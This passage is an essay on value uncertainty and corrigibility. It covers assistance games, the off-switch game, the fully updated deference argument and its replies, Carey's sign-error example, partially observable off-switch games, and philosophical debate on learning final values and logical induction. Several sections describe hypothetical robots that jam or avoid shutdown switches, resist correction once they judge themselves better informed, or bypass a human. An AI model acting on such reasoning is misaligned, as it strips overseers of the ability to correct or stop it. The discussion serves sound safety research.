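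A designer might try to block the second step by making the robot believe that it cannot learn from people's behaviour which candidate is correct, but the first step needs that behaviour to be informative. If people would do the same thing whichever candidate was correct, a more capable robot could do it too, probably better, so handing over control would have no advantage.

The third step doesn't require certainty, because an uncertain agent is cautious only while it expects to learn. A post called *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* measures the expected gain by how much the agent expects its later probabilities to differ from its present ones, and notes that this soon falls towards zero. The starting uncertainty also limits how much the agent can learn in total. A robot with three equally likely candidate utility functions can learn at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits about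 which is correct. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which builds assistants for a much larger assistance game, allows about 10^400 possible reward parameters, but identifying the right one still takes only about 1,330 bits, or the answers to 1,330 perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions.

### Three candidates, none of them correct

In MIRI's example, a robot has three candidate utility functions, U1, U2 and U3, which it considers equally likely. It believes that people pursue goals that score fairly well under whichever candidate is correct. It begins to act on U1, sees its programmers moving towards the shutdown button, and concludes that U1 must be wrong. It now considers U2 and U3 equally likely.

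Suppose the robot can score 100 by either remaining candidate if it pursues that one alone, or 50 by both if it compromises. People left to themselves would score 60 by the correct one. But unknown to the robot, a fourth function, V, describes what people actually want, and by V everything the robot might build is worthless.

| What the robot does next | Score if U2 is correct | Score if U3 is correct | Expected score | Score by V |
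|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues with U1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switches to U2 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Switches to U3 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Pursues the average of U2 and U3 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Lets people switch it off | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Resists, learns which is correct, then pursues it | 95 | 95 | 95 | 0 |

Without the last row, the robot lets people switch it off even though it considers them much worse than itself at getting results, because they only have to score more than 50. With a thousand equally likely candidates that had nothing in common, they would only have to score more than 0.1. This was the argument for expecting deference, and it is why a wide range of candidates seemed helpful.

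That advantage disappears in the last row, because the robot can be just as specific as people once it has learned which candidate is correct. It loses a little by taking time to learn, so the row shows 95 instead of 100. The outcome is worthless by V, but the robot cannot learn this from any observation, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero.

The figure of 60 may be too low. After a shutdown, people would probably build another AI, perhaps a repaired version of the same one. If the robot expected its replacement to score 98, it would let them switch it off. To expect that, it would have to believe that people's repairs would lead to higher scores under its own candidate functions. An AI that pursued V would score poorly under U2 or U3.

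### The replies

Russell's main reply in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* is that the robot in the example can be certain that people want something terrible only if it started with zero probability for everything else, a mistake no sensible designer would make. He adds that a slightly wrong final function would be acceptable, because giving people 99.9% of what they could have had is probably far better than what they would manage alone.

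He also argues that "keep observing" is also an act, so the off-switch theorem covers it. If observing is certain to be harmless, nobody has a reason to object to it. Otherwise, the robot should announce that it plans to keep observing and let people stop it. This conclusion follows if the robot thinks people judge perfectly. If it is dealing with the fallible person described above, announcing the plan risks a mistaken shutdown, which the robot could avoid by jamming the switch.

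Ivan Vendrov argues more generally that fully updated deference does not defeat the approach. He sets aside the missing candidate by assuming that V is one of the three, then asks whether the robot is right that a shutdown would be bad by V. Suppose V is U2. If the robot is right, resisting gives people 95 by their own standard, while shutting it down would give them 60. If it is wrong, it has a false belief about the world or its own abilities, and such beliefs would be dangerous in an AI of any design. Vendrov therefore thinks the objection combines two other problems: a badly chosen prior (the robot's starting probabilities), and the fact that developers may select AIs for getting things done at the expense of accurate beliefs.

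On this view, the robot would still refuse to be shut down, but we would have no reason to mind. A commenter on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* accepts this and calls the result "aligned but not corrigible". Yudkowsky calls such an AI a *sovereign*. He agrees that a perfect rule for learning human values would produce a good sovereign, and that such a rule is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves. But he thinks every rule anyone knows how to state would settle on a function far from what people want, and an AI built on such a rule would not let anyone edit it.

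Paul Christiano argues that if uncertainty stops producing deference once the robot has all the evidence, designers need a learning procedure that gives the right answer in the limit of unlimited data. Many researchers want corrigibility because they think nobody can write such a procedure, and they hoped they would not have to. They expect to choose the wrong prior, or to find that behaviour alone is not enough to identify what people value. They want the off switch for cases where V is not among the candidates, and Vendrov's assumption that V is among them excludes those cases.

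This seems right, and it doesn't refute Vendrov's argument. Uncertainty about the function does no harm, and a robot with a good prior would be worth having, but the uncertainty doesn't protect against a bad prior. Christiano mentions two ways to remain optimistic. The limit may be far off, so that deference lasts through the period when people most need it. Or, as he understands Russell to believe, cognitive science may keep pace with AI, so that the best available model of human values is always good enough for the AIs of the day.

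### Can designers make sure the true function is included?

A prior could in principle cover every function that a computer program can express, but no practical agent could reason with it. Actual assistance games, including recent ones, use a restricted set of functions and assume that it includes the true one. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the person and the robot both know the starting probabilities over goals, so the person can work out what the robot currently believes and choose actions with that in mind. *AssistanceZero* covers 10^400 possibilities, which makes it less likely that a designer has left out something obvious, but they all describe rewards in one structured environment.

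The robot also needs an accurate model of how people's wishes lead to their actions. *AssistanceZero* has the assistant respond to a fixed human policy that depends only on the current state and the person's goal. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that people's way of acting stays the same over time, which it notes was made even in earlier studies of people's mistakes. Someone who is still finding out which dishes they like may order one they will never order again. A robot that assumed the order came from a mostly rational diner who already knew their own tastes would become more confident in a wrong estimate of those tastes, and so less likely to accept correction.

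*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies an assistant that plays the same game with a person many times. The assistant never sees the person's preference, but it sees the reward each pair of actions brings. Seeing the rewards makes it easier to assist well and gives the assistant, besides the person's decisions, a source of information that the original off-switch game left out.

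In assistance games, the robot is uncertain which utility function a person has, but assumes that the person has one. *The Specification Trap* (2025), like Eckersley's paper, questions that assumption. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values cannot be weighed against each other. If people have no utility function, Russell's near-miss argument might still hold, since they could still be happier with some outcomes than with others, but nobody could say that the robot was within 0.1% of the true function.

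### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a typing mistake can leave the true utility function out of a robot's candidates, even when the designers have thought of it. In the paper's example, the robot can take a safe act worth 1 or a risky act worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky act is worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows θ, and the robot correctly believes that the person nearly always recommends the best act. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, so that the robot scores the risky act at 2 + 52θ.

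The faulty robot estimates that the risky act is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky act whatever the person recommends. It is still uncertain about θ and treats the recommendation as evidence, but every value of θ now favours the same act. In 5% of games θ is 1 and the robot is faulty, and the loss of 50 lowers the average by 2.5. The remaining games cannot make up for this, because none yields more than 2.

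Carey then adds a shutdown option, worth 0, after the robot has chosen the risky act but before the harm occurs. The option makes no difference, since 0 is also less than 2 or 54. The earlier theorems do not apply because they assume that the robot updates to the correct probabilities, and this robot's formula prevents that.

If the designers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the person can recommend the safe act and order a shutdown if the robot does anything else. This earns 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot knows it will obey the order, so it avoids the shutdown option if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes working robots shut down too. A shutdown reward that exactly matches what the robot would otherwise expect succeeds if the robot would lose something by avoiding the button, but fails if it could gain even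 slightly, for example by using the button's parts for something else.

Testing may not reveal the fault either. Carey considers a proposal in which the robot follows orders for a trial period, checks how well its model predicts them, and defers permanently if the predictions are poor. Suppose its software records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It will predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the check, and then take the bad action every time. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be a small module that engineers can verify separately, and that the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove it, even if the system's prior and reward function are wrong.

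### When each knows something the other doesn't

The original game also gives the person all the relevant information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption but keep the person perfectly rational and the goal fully shared. In their main example, someone wants to delete some files. Their operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only they know which. The robot has some code that is equally likely to be of a legacy or a modern type, and only the robot knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

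| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits, running the code averages −1 for a person with version 1.0, who presses the switch, and +2 for a person with version 2.0, who lets it run. The game is then worth 1. The pair do better if the robot runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Legacy code averages +1. Modern code averages 2.5, because a person with version 1.0 stops it and a person with version 2.0 gains 5 from it. This plan is worth 1.75 and is the only optimal one. The robot bypasses a flawless person whose goal it shares because always asking would leave its knowledge of the code unused.

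Garber and colleagues prove that a robot can always defer to a person without loss if its observations add nothing to what the person already knows, and that it never needs to defer if the person's observations add nothing to its own. The second result is close to a formal version of fully updated deference, because a robot that has learned everything a person could tell it has nothing to gain from that person's observations. This holds even if neither of them knows the whole truth.

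Giving a person more information, or a robot less, does not reliably make the robot defer more. In a variant of the file game, there are three versions of the operating system (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0) and two types of code. If the person can see only the first digit of the version, the best plan is for the robot always to wait, which is worth 1. If the person can see the full number, the best plan is for the robot to run one type of code without asking, which is worth 4/3. Waiting then becomes a signal that the code is of the other type, and a better-informed person can make more use of that signal.

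If the robot can tell the person everything it has seen, communication solves the problem, because the robot can then leave every decision to the person. Partial reports are less reliable. In some games, adding one message to the set the robot can choose from changes it from always waiting for the person to hardly ever waiting. The extra information never lowers the expected payoff of an ideally coordinated pair, so a designer who judged the system by its results would see only an improvement.

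Several recent proposals try to base deference on something other than the agent's uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) argues that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that is already trying to serve a person's utility function, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It offers a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts updates to it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the assistance game but treats shutdown as an emergency stop, whose utility does not depend on the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks the agent's goals in strict order, with the task last, so that no gain on the task can justify interfering with the switch. It also proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent, since an agent that obeys every shutdown order can do more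 harm than good before it is told to shut down, and an agent that ignores every order can leave people better off.

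## Is such an agent uncertain about its values?

The case for deference assumed that a robot can be uncertain about its own utility function and that people can help it learn what that function is. The coin-flip agent could be uncertain about any of three things: what number U assigns to a fully described world, which world is the actual one, and which candidate utility function applies.

An ideal coin-flip agent knows U completely, so it can score any world we describe to it. But it doesn't know whether the coin landed heads or tails in its own world, and that is the only reason it doesn't know whether u or −u applies. Once it sees the coin, it has nothing left to learn about its values.

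Other agents may not know how good a world is even after hearing everything about it. Suppose clips are good if some very distant digit of pi is even and bad if it is odd. The digit is the same in every possible world, so an agent could know exactly which world it was in and still need a long calculation to work out how good it is.

People can be in a similar position when they have to trade off several things they care about. Petersen gives the example of the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. Petersen imagines Raiffa scoring each university on three objectives, where the totals depend on how much weight each objective gets:

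| University | Research | Comfort | Culture | Total with weights 5, 3, 2 | Total with weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 61 | 69 |

Raiffa could know all the scores without knowing which weights were right. Petersen thinks people agonise over such choices because they believe one combination would be better for them but can't tell which. According to the story, when a colleague suggested that Raiffa apply his own theories, he replied that this decision was serious. In fact, he and his wife did the calculation, with ten objectives. They then made every commitment except the formal one and waited a week to see how they slept. The coin-flip agent would learn nothing from this test, because it already knows its weights.

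### Can an agent learn a final value?

When the coin-flip agent sees heads, it seems to learn that clips are valuable. But Petersen sets out an argument that no system can learn its final values:

1. Learning is not arbitrary change. If a cosmic ray rearranged someone's brain and happened to improve it, we wouldn't say they had learned anything.
2. A system that learns a goal must therefore adjust it in response to feedback about how well the system is doing.
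3. Feedback of this kind requires a standard of success, and the adjusted goal serves that standard.
4. A goal that serves a further standard is not final.

For example, the program AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned, by playing against itself for a few hours, to value its queen above its knights. It values the queen only as a means to winning, so it will sacrifice the queen whenever that wins the game. It did not have to learn the goal of winning, which was built in from the start.

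Petersen also explains the argument by distinguishing representations of how things are from representations of what to do. The goal "gather the purple berries" is both, because it directs the gatherer's movements and contains a hypothesis that purple berries are nourishing, which experience can correct. A final goal contains no such hypothesis, so experience cannot correct it.

The argument goes back to Aristotle and David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot influence a person's goals unless the person already has some other goal. Even the belief that an act is right would not influence someone who did not already want to be ethical. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, calls the resulting problem "Hume's dilemma". If a paperclip maximiser changes its goal for a reason, the reason shows that it had a deeper goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and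 it has not learned anything.

The argument is right that the coin-flip agent never learns U. But AlphaZero's queen helps to bring about a win, which is a separate event, whereas in a heads world more clips make the world better in themselves. Similarly, crossing the line first is what winning a race consists of, not a cause of winning. Step 4 leaves out this distinction. An agent that can't learn to have a different final goal can still learn what its final goal consists of.

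In reply to the argument, Bostrom accepts that a value learner keeps the same final goal throughout and says that learning changes "only the AI's beliefs about the goal". He doesn't count ordinary reinforcement learning as value learning, because a reinforcement learner only gets better at estimating instrumental values, while its final value remains its fixed reward function.

Petersen points out that Bostrom's reply works only if the goal is mysterious enough to the agent at first. Both the text in the sealed envelope and "do what humans would find most rewarding" meet this condition. An agent has to work out the second goal from how people behave and what they say about themselves.

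### Making a vague goal more specific

Even "maximise paperclips" is less definite than it sounds. In his 2016 paper, Petersen asks whether staples count, whether clips 20 nanometres long count, and whether clips count if nobody can ever use them because all the paper has been turned into clips. The coin-flip agent can ignore such questions only because we assumed that u is already defined for these cases.

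Petersen's own solution relies on *specificationism*, the view that some practical reasoning consists of making an abstract goal more concrete. His example is Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. We can say that Scrooge's final goal was to hoard wealth and that he exchanged it for a better one, spreading good cheer, or that he always wanted to be happy and learned that spreading cheer would make him happier than money would. Petersen is willing to call the change learning a final value under either description. He sees no sharp line between working out what a vague final goal is and finding the means to it.

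The distinction between discovering and deciding is clear for the coin-flip agent, because U gives every world a number before the agent learns anything. Scrooge discovered something about happiness if "happiness" already had a definite meaning for him. Otherwise, he partly decided what it would mean, and another miser with the same evidence could have decided differently without making a mistake.

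Petersen thinks that coherence can guide such decisions. An agent seeks coherence by adjusting its beliefs and goals, any of which it can revise, so that they fit together as well as possible. For example, someone who can't reach some grapes may look for a ladder or may stop wanting them, depending on what else they believe and want. Petersen compares the task to planning the seating at a wedding, where some guests get on and others don't, and the planner looks for the arrangement that works best overall.

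This may not escape Hume's dilemma. The 2016 paper describes coherence as a standard substantive enough to guide reasoning but too formal to count as a goal. *Machines learning values* says we could call maximal coherence the agent's true, fixed and unlearnable goal, which concedes that the agent has one final goal it doesn't learn. Petersen adds that no agent could seek coherence alone, because it needs other goals to make coherent. Those other goals strongly influence the result. The 2016 paper repeats the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible could be thoroughly coherent.

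An agent that specifies its own goal may also be tempted to choose one that is easy to achieve. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking. The fox in the fable does it when he decides the grapes he can't reach are sour. The coin-flip agent can't do this, because the coin has already landed and determined its goal.

### Wanting whatever the coin selects

The philosophical distinction between desires *de re* and *de dicto* makes Bostrom's reply more precise. *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right* explains it with the sentence "Jules wants to eat a Big Kahuna burger". Jules might see a particular burger and want it without knowing that it is a Big Kahuna, which is a desire *de re*, for the thing itself. Or he might have heard of Big Kahuna burgers and want one under that description, which is a desire *de dicto*.

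The coin-flip agent wants whatever the coin selects, de dicto. If the coin landed heads, it selected more clips, but it doesn't follow that the agent already wants more clips. In the same way, Lois Lane can want to kiss Superman without wanting to kiss Clark Kent, although they are the same man. At even odds the agent is indifferent to clips, and no fact about the coin changes that until some evidence reaches it. (Carr's rule for moral uncertainty uses a de dicto description for the same purpose.)

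Once the agent sees heads, it wants clips too. But this desire is *derivative*, meaning the agent wants clips only because making them satisfies its standing desire. If it later discovers it misread the coin, it will stop wanting them. *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?* (Bosco 2025) describes an alternative from the philosopher James Dreier, in which a person has a second-order desire to desire whatever is right. When they conclude something is right, they acquire a new desire for it as an end in itself. A coin-flip agent would have little reason to change itself in this way, just as it had little reason to rewrite itself to follow u alone.

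The burger paper is mainly about a third reading of the sentence, which the linguist Janet Fodor first identified. Suppose a Big Kahuna is any burger with a slice of pineapple and yellow hibiscus sauce. Jules might crave a burger with those ingredients without having a particular one in mind or ever having heard the name. This reading may best describe the simplest coin-flip agent. Its function is defined only in terms of clips and a coin, so it can want clips in heads worlds and fewer clips in tails worlds without any concept of "the correct candidate". The envelope agent does need a description, because its goal refers to whatever somebody wrote.

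### Is human moral uncertainty like this?

Human moral uncertainty would have the same form if people wanted to do whatever is right and were unsure only what that is. The philosopher Michael Smith finds this an unattractive picture of a good person, because he thinks good people care directly about honesty, justice and the welfare of their friends and children. He borrows an example from Bernard Williams about a man who can save either his drowning wife or a stranger. If the man saves his wife because it is the right thing to do, he has "one thought too many". Smith calls a basic desire to do whatever is right a moral *fetish*. According to Podgorski's *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, Brian Weatherson makes the same complaint about people who guide their actions by how probable they think each moral theory is.

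The complaint seems too strong. Bosco points out that we don't think it a fetish when someone wants to do whatever is good for their health. She also argues that a desire to do right can get a person to act well when their other motives oppose it. Jonas Olson describes this desire as a safety device. In his example, someone invites a self-absorbed friend to a party because leaving him out would be wrong, although at that moment they don't much care about his feelings. Hallvard Lillehammer denies in *Smith on moral fetishism* (1997) that this kind of concern is a fetish, and thinks it can also keep people acting morally while their values are changing fundamentally.

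But these replies show only that a de dicto desire can be a respectable part of someone's motivation, and the coin-flip agent has no other motivation. It would destroy clips as readily as make them, and has no feeling about clips that could make it doubt the coin. Someone unsure whether it is wrong to eat animals usually cares about animals already. If an argument seemed to show that morality required cruelty to them, that person would probably doubt the argument before becoming cruel. The coin-flip model therefore fits best when a person has no prior attachment to either answer.

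### Unsure about the rain or about the umbrella?

There is a more general reason to doubt that the coin-flip agent is uncertain about its values, which is that we could say the same of anyone who is uncertain about anything. Suppose carrying an umbrella costs you 1, getting wet costs you 10, and there is a 30% chance of rain. Taking the umbrella is worth −1, and leaving it at home is worth 0.3 × (−10) = −3. You know what you want and don't know whether it will rain. But we could also say that you have two candidate utility functions for umbrellas:

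| Candidate | Probability | Take the umbrella | Leave it at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that applies if it rains | 0.3 | −1 | −10 |
| The one that applies if it stays dry | 0.7 | −1 | 0 |

The averages are still −1 and −3, and you still take the umbrella. This works for any fact that an agent doesn't know. If s is a possible state of the world and a is an act, we can define

u_s(a) = U(a, s)

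and call u_s the candidate that applies in state s. Every agent that is unsure which state is actual is then "uncertain about its utility function".

We can also relabel in the other direction. *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems* notes that orthodox decision theory covers only uncertainty about the state of the world, such as whether it will rain. The philosopher L. A. Paul objects that we sometimes can't know how much we would value an outcome until we experience it. In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew considers a coin-toss bet in which he wins Vegemite toast on heads and loses £1 on tails. He has never eaten Vegemite, so he doesn't know what the toast is worth to him.

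His solution, which he calls the *redescription strategy*, is to include his possible utility functions u_i in the description of each state and define

u(A and S and "my utility function is u_i") = u_i(A and S)

where A is the act and S is the rest of the state. This is a meta-utility function whose selecting fact is his own taste. Suppose he thinks there is a 70% chance that the toast is worth £4 to him and a 30% chance that he would pay £4 to avoid it. If he values each pound equally, the toast is worth £1.60 on average. The bet is then worth 0.5 × 1.60 − 0.5 × 1 = £0.30, and he should accept.

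Paul worries that if people make such choices using statistics about what others enjoy, the choices will not really be their own. Pettigrew replies that he would be using the statistics to learn about himself. If a survey found that 70% of people valued being a parent highly, he might assign a 70% probability to valuing it highly himself. But he would abandon that figure if he learned that the people surveyed had very different values from his in every other respect.

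Pettigrew's bettor is unsure about something in himself, which makes it natural to say that he doesn't know his own utilities. The coin-flip agent's coin is outside it. A closer comparison is Mr. Smith, an example from the decision theorist Robert Aumann that Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, develops in several versions. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and he thinks it has a two-thirds chance of success. In one version, he will give up all worldly concerns if she dies, so that x dollars are worth x to him if she lives and −x if she dies. A gift of $90 is therefore worth

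2/3 × 90 − 1/3 × 90 = 30

If we replace the operation with a coin toss and the dollars with clips, Mr. Smith becomes a coin-flip agent with unequal odds. Yet few people would say he is unsure of his values. He doesn't know whether his wife will live, but he knows how much he would value money in either case.

Anyone who tried to infer Mr. Smith's beliefs from his bets could get them badly wrong. He would rather have no bet than one that paid him a dollar if the operation failed. An observer who assumed that Mr. Smith always wanted more money would conclude that he thought failure was less likely than an impossible event.

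### Utility as a summary of preferences

Many decision theorists would say that the coin-flip agent has only one utility function and couldn't be uncertain about it. Pettigrew calls their view the *preference-first* conception. On this view, only an agent's preferences are psychologically real. If they satisfy certain conditions, we can represent them with a set of probabilities and a utility function, but these only summarize the preferences.

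The agent's utility function is then U. It could not turn out to be u or −u, because neither fits the agent's preferences. An agent with u would prefer a tails world with 100 extra clips to a tails world with 100 fewer, but the coin-flip agent prefers the reverse. It has these preferences, and therefore a utility function, before it sees the coin.

Pettigrew points out that if utilities only summarise preferences, nobody can justify a preference by appealing to their utilities, yet people seem to do that when they explain their choices. On the alternative, *deliberative* conception, utilities are real states of mind that we consult when choosing, so we may not know some of them, as in the Vegemite example.

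Even so, the coin-flip agent counts as knowing its function. If its designers stored U in its memory and it consults U whenever it chooses, then U is its function on either conception. The deliberative conception matters more for agents that really are ignorant of their own values, like the robots that loved smoking without knowing it.

### When the label makes a difference

The word "values" may still be useful if it helps describe how an agent works. Suppose two programs both act on U. One calculates a score from the coin and the clip count. The other stores u and −u separately, with a weight for each, and updates the weights as evidence comes in. They make the same choices while both work correctly. But if a fault froze the weights at even odds, the second program would stay indifferent to clips even after it saw the coin. An engineer looking for that fault would have good reason to say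 the second program was uncertain about its values.

For people, whether uncertainty is called moral or descriptive might even affect what they ought to do. Robinson, in *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?*, discusses philosophers who think that what we ought to do depends on our uncertainty about descriptive facts, but not on our uncertainty about moral ones. She uses an example from MacAskill and Ord in which Sophie is certain that it is wrong to eat any animal that is a person, but is unsure whether chickens are persons. Suppose eating chicken is worth −10 if chickens are persons and +2 if they aren't, and Sophie thinks the two are equally likely.

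If Sophie doesn't know what chickens can experience, her uncertainty is descriptive. Eating one has an expected value of −4, so she shouldn't. If she knows what they experience but doesn't know what makes something a person in the moral sense, these philosophers count only the moral truth. If chickens are not in fact persons, eating one is worth +2, so she should. MacAskill and Ord object that it would be bizarre if Sophie had to go to great lengths to find out which kind of uncertainty she has, as this view might require. Robinson replies that it can be worth investigating other features of one's uncertainty, such as its exact degree, so investigating its kind may not be so strange.

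To tell the two kinds apart, Robinson first asks whether the uncertainty would go away if the person knew every descriptive fact. The coin-flip agent's would, because how the coin landed is a descriptive fact. But this test also counts some moral uncertainty as descriptive. In Robinson's example, Tia is torn between two moral theories as she decides whether doctors should inject her child with a serum that doubles intelligence. The example also includes an AI that knows everything and always answers truthfully. What the AI would say about the theories is a descriptive fact, and knowing it would end Tia's uncertainty, even though her uncertainty is plainly moral.

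Robinson's second test therefore excludes any descriptive fact that Tia would know if she knew the moral truth. This excludes the AI's answer, and Tia is still uncertain. But the test could also exclude the result of the coin flip, because if the coin-flip agent knew that clips were good, it would know that the coin had landed heads. To avoid this, we have to restrict the test to *fundamental* moral or evaluative facts, a category that Robinson's definitions already use. The coin-flip agent knows U, which is fundamental for it. The fact that clips are good isn't fundamental, because it follows from U and the result of the coin flip.

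The two cases differ in the direction of explanation. Clips are good for the coin-flip agent because the coin landed heads, whereas the AI would say "Theory A" because Theory A is true. Podgorski gives a more everyday example of the second kind of case. His friend Ulrikke is wise and good, and spends her Saturdays volunteering for whatever she judges to be the worthiest cause. Finding her at the homeless shelter would be some evidence that relieving poverty was the worthiest cause, but her being there wouldn't make it so.

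By this standard, the coin-flip agent is uncertain about a fact, not about what ultimately matters to it. The same is true of the envelope agent, provided it can understand the note. Its goal is to do what the note says, so it has no reason to ask whether the author chose the right values. A person could read the whole note, learn everything about its author, and still wonder whether those values were worth pursuing.

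## Value uncertainty that no observation settles

The coin-flip agent only has to look at its coin, but no observation would settle some doubts about value. An example is the agent that wants more clips if a distant digit of pi is even and fewer if it is odd. If the digit is even, U is u. The expected utility formula assigns probabilities to possible worlds, and the digit is the same in all of them, so the formula cannot represent the agent's doubt.

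*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. The output may depend on a coin toss we didn't see, or on whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. We can work out the digit by reasoning alone, but not the coin toss.

Standard probability theory cannot represent doubt about the digit. It requires that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. Any true statement of arithmetic follows from "1 + 1 = 2". So if the digit is even, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2. I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

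One response is to add impossible worlds, including some where the digit is odd. LessWrong's wiki entry *Logical Uncertainty* points out that such worlds are hard to imagine, whereas we can easily picture a coin having landed the other way. *Impossible worlds and partial belief* (Elliott, 2017) raises a more technical difficulty: most of the propositions we can build from such worlds are inexpressible. Even with these worlds, we would still need to know how much probability to give them.

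### What a theory of logical uncertainty must supply

What the agent needs is a number q for "the digit is even" that reflects how far its calculations have got. Then, if E(u | a) is the expected clip count after act a,

EU(a) = q × E(u | a) − (1 − q) × E(u | a) = (2q − 1) × E(u | a)

At q = 0.5 the agent is indifferent to clips, just as it was with the fair coin. A theory of logical uncertainty must specify what q should be before the agent does the calculation, how q should change as the calculation proceeds, and how q should be consistent with the agent's other probabilities. MIRI's *New report* (2015) stated that no satisfactory theory existed.

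*Logical Induction* gave a partial answer the next year, modeled on a stock market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if, roughly, no trader with limited risk and an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from it over time. A strategy is efficient if the time needed to compute it for a given day grows no faster than some power of the day number.

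Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "this digit is even" and "this digit is odd" at 60 cents each for later and later digits. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 and will owe $1, because exactly one of them is true. Repeating this for every digit brings unlimited profit, so a logical inductor's two prices must approach a total of $1, even for digits it hasn't had time to calculate. Similarly, if it kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents, a trader could sell a share for every digit and pay out on only about a tenth of them. The price therefore settles near 10 cents, provided nobody has a quick way to predict the digits.

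Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties people have wanted from such a theory and prove that their algorithm has versions of the first twelve. For an agent whose selecting fact is mathematical, the most useful of these is trust in its own later reasoning. In the long run, a logical inductor's present probability for a claim matches the probability it expects to have after more thought. This is conservation of expected evidence again, applied to reasoning rather than observation. Without it, an agent could have a motive to avoid thinking about its values.

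But the guarantees are about the long run. A logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on any finite number of days, so the criterion does not constrain what an agent believes today about the one digit that determines its goal. The algorithm also uses resources inefficiently and doesn't choose what to think about. If our agent has 100 button presses and the calculation would use up ten of them, pressing immediately at even odds has an expected value of 0, and calculating first has an expected value of 90. The agent should calculate first, but it needs a decision theory as well as logical induction to work that out.

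The agent could do this calculation without any outside information. People can help by lending it a faster computer, but they have no special knowledge of the digit, so it has less reason to defer to them than it would if its goal depended on what they wanted.

Computing the googolth digit of pi (number 10^100) would take more steps than any foreseeable computer could perform. If that digit selects the agent's utility function, then unless someone finds a shortcut, the agent must act on the average of its candidates, as it did with the sealed quantum coin. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, would be even harder to settle, because the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it. A market that paid out only on proof would price both the hypothesis and its negation at zero. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains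 how logical induction avoids this by valuing shares using all the assignments of true and false that are consistent with what the reasoner has proved so far. The two prices then still add up to $1, and the agent would never be certain of either candidate, however long it thought.

### Probabilities left over when every fact is known

For the coin-flip agent, the correctness probability P(C(u) | w) was always 0 or 1. Armstrong notes that his 2015 formula also allows values in between, even for an agent that has collected all the morally relevant information. He calls this moral uncertainty.

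It is hard to see what the agent would be uncertain about. Suppose that in every world the clip function has a correctness probability of 0.7 and the staple function has 0.3. Then

U(w) = 0.7 × clips(w) + 0.3 × staples(w)

An agent certain that it valued clips and staples in a ratio of seven to three would have the same function. Since no discovery can change the 0.7, the uncertain agent never waits or asks for advice about which candidate is correct, and nobody can correct it on that point.

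The agent with the sealed coin also acts on an average, but its choice turns out well or badly by its own standard, even if it never finds out which. By contrast, with a leftover probability of 0.7, making 100 clips scores 70 in every world, so the "probability" is just a weight and the agent has nothing to be right or wrong about.

Such a weight can still do harm. The less trusting AI in *Cake, or death!* remained only 99% certain that murder was bad, in a world where every programmer it asked said it was. Suppose the main candidate scores a murder at −100 and a candidate with the remaining 1% scores it at +10,000. The expected value of a murder is then −99 + 100 = +1. More evidence might remove the 1% if it reflected missing evidence, but not if it remains after all the evidence is in.

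A moral realist could reply that the remaining uncertainty is about the moral truth, which a description of the ordinary facts leaves out. Adding it to the description would bring the probability back to 0 or 1. Many realists also think that basic moral truths, like the digits of pi, are the same in every possible world. If so, a good argument might shift the 0.7, and designers would want to allow for that. But if they let the weights change as the agent thinks, they recreate the naive cake-or-death agent, which may refuse to think for the same reason it refused to ask. They can avoid this by defining the fact that selects the utility function as what the argument would show.

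### Versions of an act that nobody has considered

London and Mohseni study agents that have not worked out their values in enough detail to have a complete utility function. In their example, an arborist and a baker have to share an orange. The arborist has considered splitting it, but has not noticed that the baker could take either the rind or the fruit.

They use the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, which treats acts as propositions and values each act by averaging over the ways it could be true. The framework has no smallest propositions, so we can always divide an act further. *Refining* an act means dividing it into versions that the agent had not considered.

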